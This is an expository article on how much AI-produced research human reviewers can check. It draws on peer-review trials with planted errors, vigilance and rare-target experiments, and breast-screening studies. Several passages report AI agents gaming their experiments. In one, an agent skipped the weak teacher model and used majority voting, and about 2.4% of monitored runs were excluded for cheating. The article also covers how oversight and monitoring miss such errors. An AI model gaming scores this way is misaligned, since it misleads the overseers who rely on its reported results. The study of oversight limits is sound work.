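# Limits on how much research output human reviewers can check

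## What it means to check a piece of research

In human review, a person with the right training examines technical work and decides whether others should rely on it. Journals ask referees to review papers, software companies ask engineers to review code changes, and mathematicians read one another's proofs. Reviewers miss errors, and they work slowly compared with the AI systems that now produce papers, proofs and code in bulk. It has therefore become important in practice to know how much a skilled person can check and how many errors get through, especially in alignment research, where AI systems have started to do the research themselves.

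Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A model can meet far more situations than anyone can test, so researchers rely on proxies such as fixed sets of test tasks, records of how a model behaves in use, and agents that try to provoke it into misbehaving, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. In automated alignment research, AI systems do this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, and set them to work on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. People chose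 the kinds of misbehaviour and the tests that produced the scores, leaving the agents to choose the methods.

Someone still has to judge the results, partly because a good score can come from bad work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some agents raised their scores by getting round the task they were meant to solve. Scientists in most fields correct mistakes by building on results and noticing when those results fail. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a new system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. In the kind of plan they examine, each generation of AI also helps to produce the safety evidence for the next, so an error that reviewers miss could distort later work.

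### Rates, capacity and coverage

An *output* is one piece of work that needs checking, such as a paper, a proof, an experiment report or a code change. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour reading 200 lines of code that contain ten errors, and finds seven of them. Her *review rate*, the amount of material she covers per hour, is 200 lines. Her *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that she finds, is 70%. Neither figure means much without the other, because she could double her review rate by skimming but would probably find fewer errors.

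*Review capacity* is the number of outputs that a group of reviewers can check in a given time at a given depth. Three reviewers like this one, each with four spare hours a week, can check twelve outputs of this size a week. *Coverage* is the share of all outputs that at least one person reviews. If AI agents deliver sixty such outputs a week, coverage is at most 20%. If all sixty resemble the first one, they contain 600 faults, of which the reviewers find 84, or 14%. So most faults can go unnoticed even when reviewers catch a respectable share of the faults in the work they read.

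Two people who have both reviewed a paper may have checked it at different depths. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers a study of AI agents that planned, ran and published their own experiments. Evaluation based on the manuscript text alone missed errors in the experimental code, and in one of the agents' laboratories, running the code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI review had not caught. A tally of reviewed outputs counts both kinds of review equally.

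Capacity in this sense also assumes that a reviewer could check the work given enough time, which is not always true. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers gave theoretical problems to groups of agents and within weeks got back work that they expect to take months to review. They report that they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide what to trust. Hiring more reviewers with the same skills would help only with the shortage of time.

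### Three jobs called checking

Checking research can mean at least three things: confirming that a step is correct, finding what is missing or wrongly designed, and judging whether the result supports the claim based on it. The earlier Anthropic experiment contains an example of each.

In that experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only guidance from a weaker "teacher" model. The teacher stood in for people who must one day supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

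To confirm a step, a reviewer checks whether something on the page is right, such as whether the program computes the score by the stated formula, whether a second run gives 0.97 again, or whether one line of a proof follows from the line before it. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks *crisp*, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Software can do much of this work, but its verdict may not cover the author's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates the claim, the artefact that a tool runs (a script, a simulation, a theorem in formal notation) and the tool's verdict, which covers only the artefact. The paper cites a formal version of a mathematical estimate, written for the proof-checking program Lean, that used *m* + 5 derivatives where *m* + 4 was correct. It also notes that if a translator reads "odd"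 as "prime", the formal statement still compiles. Lean can be right about every line while the author's own theorem remains unchecked. Similarly, a statistical script may run perfectly on a different sample from the one named in the study.

Omissions and design flaws are harder to find, because there may be no faulty line. On Anthropic's mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher model and told the strong model to choose the most common answer every time. The program could run as written and the score could be accurate, so a reviewer who confirmed each step would find nothing wrong. But the experiment had lost its purpose, because no weak model was supervising the strong one. (Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.) In a smaller example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent might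 save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

It is easier to verify a reviewer's report that a paper lacks a control experiment than her report that nothing is missing. Other people can check the first by looking at the paper, but they can confirm the second only by repeating the whole search, and their search may have the same blind spots. This asymmetry affects every attempt to measure reviewers' work.

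The remaining job is to judge whether the result supports the claim. Even if 0.97 is accurate and the agents earned it honestly, a reviewer still has to decide whether it shows that their method would help people supervise stronger AI systems. Anthropic's researchers tried the best method on other kinds of task and got 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. They then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. They add that they tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the null result is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues had to make similar judgements about their own figures, because of two problems that rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed. Their agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but each agent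 score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which pushes it upwards, and the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat the figures as a direct comparison.

Alignment research needs a lot of this last kind of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues use the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* for tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is combining many findings into one estimate of whether a new system is safe. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that it is, but all rest on the same unproven assumption about how AI systems behave. A reviewer could correctly pass every paper and still end up far too confident about the system. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI agents to take over running experiments well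 before they take over the theoretical work of deciding what to aim for, since theoretical work offers no verifiable signal of progress. He counts designing tests and metrics as part of that theoretical work. If he is right, the first and most numerous outputs will be the ones whose steps are easiest to confirm, and their value will depend on tests that are much harder to judge.

Skill at one of these jobs may not carry over to another. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams tried to reproduce published research. Human-only teams succeeded 94% of the time and teams with AI assistance 91%, a negligible gap, while teams led by AI managed about 37%. The human-only teams also found more coding errors. Reproducing a result and noticing what is wrong with it seem to be partly separate abilities, though one summary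 of one study is weak evidence for that.

### Counting the errors that nobody found

A detection rate is a fraction:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{errors present}}$$

A reviewer can count the errors she found, but she can't work out what share of the total that is, because she doesn't know how many she missed. If she finds seven faults in an ordinary program, there may be only those seven or there may be seventy. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their agents and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. The true share of cheating runs could be different, because the monitoring may have missed some or flagged honest ones.

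An experimenter can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting a known number in a piece of work, giving it to reviewers who do not know where they are, and counting how many they report. The resulting rate applies only to the planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. There is reason to expect natural errors to be harder to spot in AI-written research. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates the surviving mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A detection rate from planted human-style errors would then overstate how well reviewers catch the natural ones. As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

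An organisation can estimate the total number of faults without planting any. It can wait and count the faults that come to light later, which gives a minimum, since some may never surface. Or two reviewers can work separately and compare lists. If one finds seven faults, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, the first reviewer caught two thirds of what the second caught. If she also caught two thirds of all the faults, the total is about ten or eleven. This estimate is too low when both reviewers notice the same conspicuous faults and miss the same subtle ones, as reviewers with similar training may well do. Eigner and colleagues make a parallel point about AI systems. If two systems misread a claim in the same way, they will agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they read it correctly.

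### False alarms

A *false alarm* is a report of an error where there is none. A detection rate needs a false alarm figure beside it, because a reviewer who marked all 200 lines of the program as faulty would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless. Suppose that each fault takes up one line, and that the reviewer in the example marks seven of the ten faults and two sound lines. Two of her nine marks are wrong, which is 22%, but she has marked only two of the 190 sound lines, or about 1%. Either number could reasonably be called a false alarm rate, but when errors become rare, the first rises sharply while the second can stay the same. If she checks a cleaner program in the same way, with one fault in 200 lines, she will mark about two sound lines on average and catch the single fault 70% of the time. Roughly three quarters of the marks that somebody then has to look into will be wrong.

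Trials with planted errors measure false alarms less well than they measure detection. When a reviewer objects to a passage that nobody altered, she may be wrong or she may have found an error in the original, so an expert has to settle each case. Formal proof checking is simpler in this respect. Eigner and colleagues note that when an AI system searches for a proof and a small trusted program checks it, a mistake in the search can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. A true theorem can therefore fail the check, but a theorem that passes can be trusted as formally stated.

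### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Only trials with planted errors measure detection rates directly. Experiments on sustained attention also control the number of targets, and they show how detection changes as people tire or targets become rare. But their targets are simple signals, very different from flaws in an argument. Code inspection data relate the review rate to the number of faults found, but the total number of faults is usually unknown.

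Records from companies and open-source projects document a large volume of real work. They are the best source on coverage because they can show how many pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) receive a written comment from a person and how long they wait for one, but they contain little about what reviewers missed. Surveys of referees report how many hours referees remember spending and how many requests they remember receiving. The history of mathematical proofs provides only a handful of cases and no rates, but it is the closest record of experts trying, sometimes for years, to judge work at the edge of what they can follow.

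## Trials that planted errors in papers sent to referees

Much of the direct evidence on how many errors a skilled reader finds comes from two medical journals, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In the 1990s and early 2000s, their editors planted errors in manuscripts and sent the manuscripts to the journals' own referees. On average, a referee reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors.

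### Three trials at two journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. According to *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments on peer review, these included inconsistent statistics and misread findings. The team sent the altered paper to 420 referees and received 221 reports. They mainly wanted to test whether hiding the authors' names from referees or making referees sign their reports improves reviews.

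In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) invented a study in which the heart drug propranolol supposedly relieved migraine. Boudreau describes the ten major and thirteen minor errors they wrote into it. The manuscript gave no criteria for who could take part. Its fictional investigators flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment, and their statistics did not support their conclusions. Other problems included duplicated tables, misspelled drug names and a few made-up references. Two months before sending out the manuscript, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* told its referees that it would soon assess their performance, without saying how or when, and let them opt out. It sent the manuscript to 262 referees, and 203 returned a review.

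The largest of the three trials, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training makes referees better. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers, all reporting randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign participants to groups by chance). Just under half of the 1,256 *BMJ* referees they considered agreed to take part. Everyone reviewed one paper at the start. One group then attended a full day of training, another received similar material to study alone, and a control group got nothing. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

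Schroter, Black and colleagues later published the error counts for the trial's 607 referees in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). The counts of minor errors below come from *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on quality control at established journals.

| Trial | Reviews returned | Planted errors | Average found per referee | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
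| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues, major errors | 203 | 10 | about 3.2 | 32% |
| Baxt and colleagues, minor errors | 203 | 13 | about 3.3 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, major errors, paper 1 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Major errors, paper 2 | as above | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Major errors, paper 3 | as above | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Minor errors, all three papers | as above | 5 | 0.85 to 1.09 | 17% to 22% |

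Individual referees differed a lot. On the first paper in the training trial, they found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* when it ran these trials, writes in *Peer review* (2006) that nobody ever spotted all the errors and some referees spotted none. Editors could partly tell who the better referees were. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared the marks editors had given 124 referees for ordinary reviews with the number of flaws the same referees reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated referees reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

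### The errors that referees missed

In all three papers of the training trial, referees most often caught biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it. Referees were less likely to notice errors about a study's context, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about these. Clinical researchers learn to check the randomisation first, but a referee presumably needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to see that a study misrepresents its context.

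Referees may also look harder at results they dislike. In an early experiment that Boudreau reviews, Mahoney (1977) sent behavioural scientists different versions of one paper, all with the same methods section and a deliberate internal contradiction. About 71% of referees noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, compared with about 31% when the results supported it. Only 67 people took part, split across five versions, so much of the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, reviewers would check a finding less carefully when they hope it is true, for instance that a new system is safe.

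*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used real errors instead of planted ones. It took a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure and asked 260 readers in seven countries to search its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true. For example, the report gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. On average, readers found 4.7% of the 39 known discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

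This rate is far below the 25% to 33% from the planted-error trials, but the two are not directly comparable. Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and among readers who recorded their time, the median was 20 minutes. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time are a closer match for journal referees, and they found 11.5%. Most of the discrepancies also involved arithmetic and consistency within tables, which referees may not see as their job to check. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the worry that natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones. It also suggests that referees should not be the main defence against wrong numbers, since software can recompute them.

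Cole's data are more useful for judging whether extra readers would make up for one reader's misses. If each referee independently caught 29% of the major errors, two would catch about half between them and three about 64%. This assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but Cole's readers found some discrepancies much more often than others. Even so, 82% of readers missed the most conspicuous one, a difference between the two patient groups at the start of the study. None of the 260 noticed that the report implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. If every reader had had the same 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, the probability of all 260 missing a given one would have been about four in a million. Extra readers mostly find the easy errors again, so the 64% is too optimistic, perhaps by a wide margin.

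Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies in the report after prolonged analysis, and their participants between them found two more, so the report may contain more than 39.

### Time, blinding and knowing about the test

Bruce and colleagues (2016) report in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* that trained referees in the *BMJ* training trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and the control group 109, with standard deviations of about 70 minutes. Some referees must therefore have spent several times as long as others. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, but Schroter and colleagues report that referees found slightly more errors in it, possibly because its errors were easier to find.

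In Cole's experiment, readers who took longer tended to find more discrepancies, but the rank correlation was only 0.22 (1 would mean that the slowest readers always found the most). Neither study assigned referees a fixed amount of time. A conscientious referee may both take longer and find more, so these figures can't show how much more a referee would find with an extra hour.

Hiding the authors' names did not help referees find more weaknesses. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, the groups of referees found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses out of eight, with no statistically significant differences between signed and unsigned reports or between referees who did and did not know who the authors were. However, the odds of recommending rejection were only about half as high among referees who did not know. Boudreau cautions that each group was small, so the trial could have missed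 a modest effect.

One group in that trial did not know that it was taking part in a study, and it did no better or worse than the others. People who know they are being observed may try harder, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of blinding and unmasking on the quality of peer review*, looked for this effect among referees and found no sign of it. In the training trial, every referee knew that they were in a study. A few searched the literature, discovered that the manuscripts came from published papers, and either assumed that the work must be good or guessed that errors had been planted and looked harder for them.

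### What training changed

On the second paper, referees in the control group reported an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors (24%), compared with 3.14 (35%) for those who had studied the package alone and 2.96 (33%) for those who had attended the training day. On the third paper, six months later, the trained groups still reported more errors, 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, but Schroter and colleagues no longer found a significant difference after adjusting for each referee's starting point and the number of comparisons. The gap narrowed mostly because the untrained referees did better on the third paper. Referees in the group with the highest average in the trial, 3.37, still did not report 63% of the major errors.

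Training had a more lasting effect on referees' verdicts. Among those who had studied alone, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right answer, but because all three papers were bad, it is unclear whether training made referees better at telling good work from bad or only stricter.

Smith thought the trial might have failed because most of the referees had been reviewing for years and had settled habits, and that younger ones might learn more. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality*, later tried a stronger treatment on newcomers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, pairing them with highly rated senior referees for their first three reviews. Boudreau reports that editors, who marked each review out of five, gave the mentored referees an average of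 about 3.5 and the others 3.4. In two earlier trials at the same journal, written feedback from editors made no difference either. All three trials used editors' marks instead of planted errors, but Callaham's comparison indicates that the marks track error-finding to some extent.

Reviewers seem to do better with a narrower job. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) compared journals' usual peer review with early-career researchers trained on an online checklist tool. The early-career researchers were more accurate at spotting incomplete reporting of randomised trials. The training probably mattered, because a checklist alone achieved little when Cobo and colleagues (2007) randomised manuscripts at a Spanish medical journal to different kinds of review. Papers improved by 4.7 points on a reporting-quality scale when referees had a suggested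 checklist and by 4.5 when they did not. Adding a statistical reviewer raised quality by a further 5.5 points on average, but Boudreau notes that those papers also had one more reader, so the gain may not come from statistical skill alone.

These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to expand review capacity quickly. Short courses do not turn average referees into good ones, and even several months of mentoring had no visible effect. An organisation can pick its better referees by looking at their past reviews, as *Annals* could have done with its editors' ratings, but that only shifts more work onto a group whose hours are limited.

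### Did referees just stop writing?

These trials count the errors a referee wrote down, which may be fewer than she noticed. Someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reviewed a *BMJ* paper containing eight deliberate errors without knowing that it was an experiment. She told the editors that the paper was probably beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered more detail on request, but nobody asked for it. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their referees may have done the same.

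She is surely right that this lowers the counts, especially in the migraine trial, where only 15 of the 203 referees recommended acceptance. But it cannot explain all the errors that referees missed. At least three in ten referees in the training trial did not recommend rejecting the first paper, so they had no reason to stop early. Yet Schroter and colleagues found that such referees reported fewer errors than those who rejected, though part of this difference is circular, because finding errors leads referees to reject. Fewer than 40% of the referees who did not recommend rejection mentioned biased randomisation, the error that referees caught most often. Participants in Cole's experiment only had to look for discrepancies, without reaching a verdict, and 62% found none, so stopping after the first discrepancy cannot explain what they missed.

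A referee who undercounts the errors in a paper can still do the job by naming one fatal flaw, because an editor needs to know only whether to publish. Boudreau makes this case for the migraine trial, where 7% of referees favoured acceptance. At that rate, a panel of three would produce a majority for acceptance less than 1.5% of the time. He concludes from the wider literature that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. How well it filters depends on the journal, though. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fabricated cancer paper with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it.

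The migraine paper was also an easy case, because it had 23 faults and a referee needed to notice only one or two serious ones to reject it. Suppose a paper has a single fatal flaw that each referee has a 30% chance of seeing. Three independent referees would all miss it about 34% of the time. Research that others will build on quickly, including most of what AI agents produce about the safety of later systems, may resemble this example more than the migraine paper. For such work, the detection rate for individual errors matters more than the rejection rate.

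### What these trials leave out

Most of the referees were clinicians and medical researchers reading accounts of clinical trials, and they were unpaid. They were not always specialists in the topic. Schroter and colleagues chose papers on medical records and communication so that all the referees could understand them, and Boudreau doubts that 200 emergency physicians all knew much about migraine research. Paid specialists reviewing work in their own narrow fields might catch more errors.

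The referees also had only the manuscript, without the data or programs behind it. Smith recalls that the *BMJ* asked authors for raw data once or twice and found that checking it was difficult, expensive and slow. Some faults can be found only by checking raw data. A reviewer of an AI agent's experiment would often have the code, but the trials don't show how many more errors she would find with it or how many hours that would take.

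Referees can also misjudge sound work, and the training trial did not measure how often they did. Smith cites a study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented authors and institutions. Three journals recognised their paper. Of the other nine papers, the journals rejected eight, citing poor quality. The study tested bias towards prestigious institutions, but it also gives a reason not to treat every rejection of a sabotaged paper as proof that the referee noticed the planted errors.

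People wrote all these manuscripts and chose all the planted errors. Boudreau remarks that software could now detect many of the faults in the migraine paper. If software removes the objective errors before a person reads the work, the remaining errors will be harder to find on average, and a detection rate of 32% would be too high. Bowkis and colleagues propose having AI agents hide the errors, which would be a better guide to AI-written research, provided that the agents choose the kinds of mistake that AI systems make.

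The other large gap is that none of these trials varied how many papers a referee had to read. Godlee and Baxt sent each referee one paper, and Schroter sent three over most of a year. Boudreau notes that experiments on peer review rarely measure cost or delay. The trials' detection rates are for referees with one manuscript and about three weeks to return it, so they don't show how many errors a referee would catch when reading ten papers in a day.

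## Experiments on sustained attention and rare errors

A referee who reads ten papers in a day might do worse on the tenth than on the first because her attention has faded, or because nine sound papers have led her to expect another. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, mostly in people who watch dials and screens. More recently, medical researchers have looked for them in specialists who read X-rays.

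### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He built a clock whose single pointer moved round the dial in equal jumps. At rare, irregular moments it jumped twice as far, which the observer had to report. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch the clock for two hours and published the results in 1948. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments with many other tasks, the fall was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

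Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history of the research, *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that observers drift off because the task is mentally demanding, whereas psychologists had long assumed that it demanded too little of them. Observers rate the mental workload of such tasks as high on a standard questionnaire, as Grier et al. (2003) point out, and they become less engaged and more distressed as the task gets harder. The benefit of a half-hour rest fits this account, although the telephone call may just have roused people.

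### Failing to notice and declining to report

Detections can fall for two reasons. The observer may get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or she may see as well as before but report a jump only when she is surer. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that signals give more on average, and that she reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from other events, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that she is more reluctant to report:

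$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the share of other events that she wrongly reports, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Suppose again that a reviewer marks 70% of the faulty lines in a program and about 1% of the sound ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.8. Two hours later she marks only half of the faulty lines. If she still marks 1% of the sound lines, her *d′* has dropped to 2.3, and she has become worse at recognising faults. If she now marks only 0.2% of the sound lines, her *d′* is still 2.8, and she has only become more reluctant to mark lines. In a program with 190 sound lines, she would mark about two of them in the first case and, on average, fewer than one in the second, so it would take many programs to tell which had happened.

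Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s mostly suggested that observers detected fewer signals over time because they became more reluctant to report them. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed these experiments and concluded that observers consistently became stricter about what they reported as a session went on, which often accounted for the entire fall in detections. Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, at intervals of 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listening for a slightly louder tone lost sensitivity at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. People listening for a tone inside a burst of noise did not lose sensitivity at either speed.

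See and colleagues (1995) found a more general loss when they pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, according to Klein and Feltmate. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last parts of the session by a measure of the random variation in scores. The average result was 0.71, and most conditions showed some loss, including many without Parasuraman's combination of features. When observers had to remember a physical standard such as loudness, the average was 0.72 for fast events and 0.38 for slow ones. Tasks with symbols, such as spotting a zero among blurred digits, are a little closer to reading. But 30 of the 39 conditions of this kind combined fast events with no need to remember a standard, so they provide little evidence about slow, deliberate work.

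Thomson and colleagues later argued that some of this loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Observers in modern experiments often raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. When they become stricter about reporting a target, only their detections drop, so their calculated sensitivity falls. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words that named four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in the names of other animals to prompt false alarms. Sensitivity fell when they counted all the words, but not when they counted only the targets and the other animal names, although people still became stricter.

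Other researchers dispute this argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far in ruling out any loss of sensitivity. They also note that some observers may stop attending for a while, which lowers detections and false alarms together and is hard to distinguish from the other explanations. A recent conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, again supports growing reluctance to report a signal. Reluctance is therefore the better-supported effect. A loss of sensitivity is most plausible when events come fast and are hard to tell apart.

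Some of the observers' reluctance to report signals may be reasonable. They tend to start a session expecting more signals than there are, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, found strong support for this explanation.

### When targets are rare

Expectations also affect people who search for something rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *prevalence effect*. At the 30% miss rate, a searcher who examined 1,000 bags containing ten weapons would miss three on average.

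Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which radiologists and American airport screeners showed it too. Both groups search for very rare targets. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

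Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The early explanation was that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target they do not expect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) adds that searchers can get into the habit of answering "nothing here" and do so too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage from the task more often when they rarely find anything.

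The effect is also hard to reduce. Adding images known to contain a target makes targets less rare, but the 2016 study of screening protocols found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

The prevalence effect is a reason to be cautious about detection rates from trials with planted errors. Every manuscript in the medical journal trials contained many errors, whereas a reviewer who finds a serious fault in one output out of a hundred is much closer to Wolfe's 1% condition. If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of them, even while the total number missed falls.

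### Breast screening in England

Breast screening is a repetitive search for a rare target, so both effects could matter. In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of around 35 women, usually in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women.

In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether two readers find more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that at least one of them is fresh at each end. The second reader reversed the order in half of the batches. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 37,688 batches and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when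 they used the same order. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than about one extra cancer per 2,500 women.

The remedy seems to have failed because individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case of a batch as in the first. Over the batch, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so they raised fewer false alarms.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for the decrement to show fully. The same team examined longer runs in a later analysis of the same data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). They joined batches that a reader had examined without a pause of 20 minutes or more, which gave runs of up to 200 women and, for most readers, more than two hours of work. They also included cancers found within three years of screening,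 to estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers that readers caught did not change over the run. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Readers who recall women on very slight signs can become stricter and miss almost no additional cancers, because nearly all the women they no longer recall are healthy. The same would not be true of readers who are strict from the start. In an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but they also found 5% fewer cancers. That study did not count missed cancers, and the Norwegian and English programmes differ in several ways, including how long readers spend on each case.

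The English readers also chose when to take a break, so those who felt their attention slipping could have stopped. The data cannot show how they would have done if they had carried on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did find the same pattern in short and long sessions, so the result does not come from a few fast readers who work for longer.

### Long and busy shifts

Radiologists make more errors late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) describes a study in which Ruutiainen and colleagues compared ten trainee radiologists' first reports on 8,062 images with the final reports. The trainees worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies, those that could affect a patient, occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier ones.

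Hanna and colleagues examined 2,922,377 examinations across many specialties and found more major discrepancies in longer shifts, busier shifts and towards the end of shifts. Chance cannot plausibly explain a pattern in so many examinations, but neither study assigned shifts at random, and busy or late hours may also bring more urgent and difficult cases.

These findings are compatible with the English ones, because ten hours of mixed work can tire someone who could manage two hours of mammograms. The effect of time of day seems more complicated. The English readers were most accurate at ruling out cancer later in a session, and they raised the most false alarms in their first session after at least eight hours away. Hanna's finding about volume is probably the most relevant to review capacity. It suggests that an organisation cannot work out how much a reviewer can check in a day by scaling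 up the number of outputs they check well in two hours.

### Why laboratory and clinic disagree

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database. Only four of them had examined real working conditions before their own study did. A brief wartime report on radar found a decrement after 30 to 45 minutes, while a study of 16 radar operators found none. The third study divided 22 airport baggage screeners into a group that worked for 20 minutes and a group that could work for up to an hour, taking breaks when they chose. Both groups caught the same share of simulated threats. The fourth was the Norwegian mammogram study.

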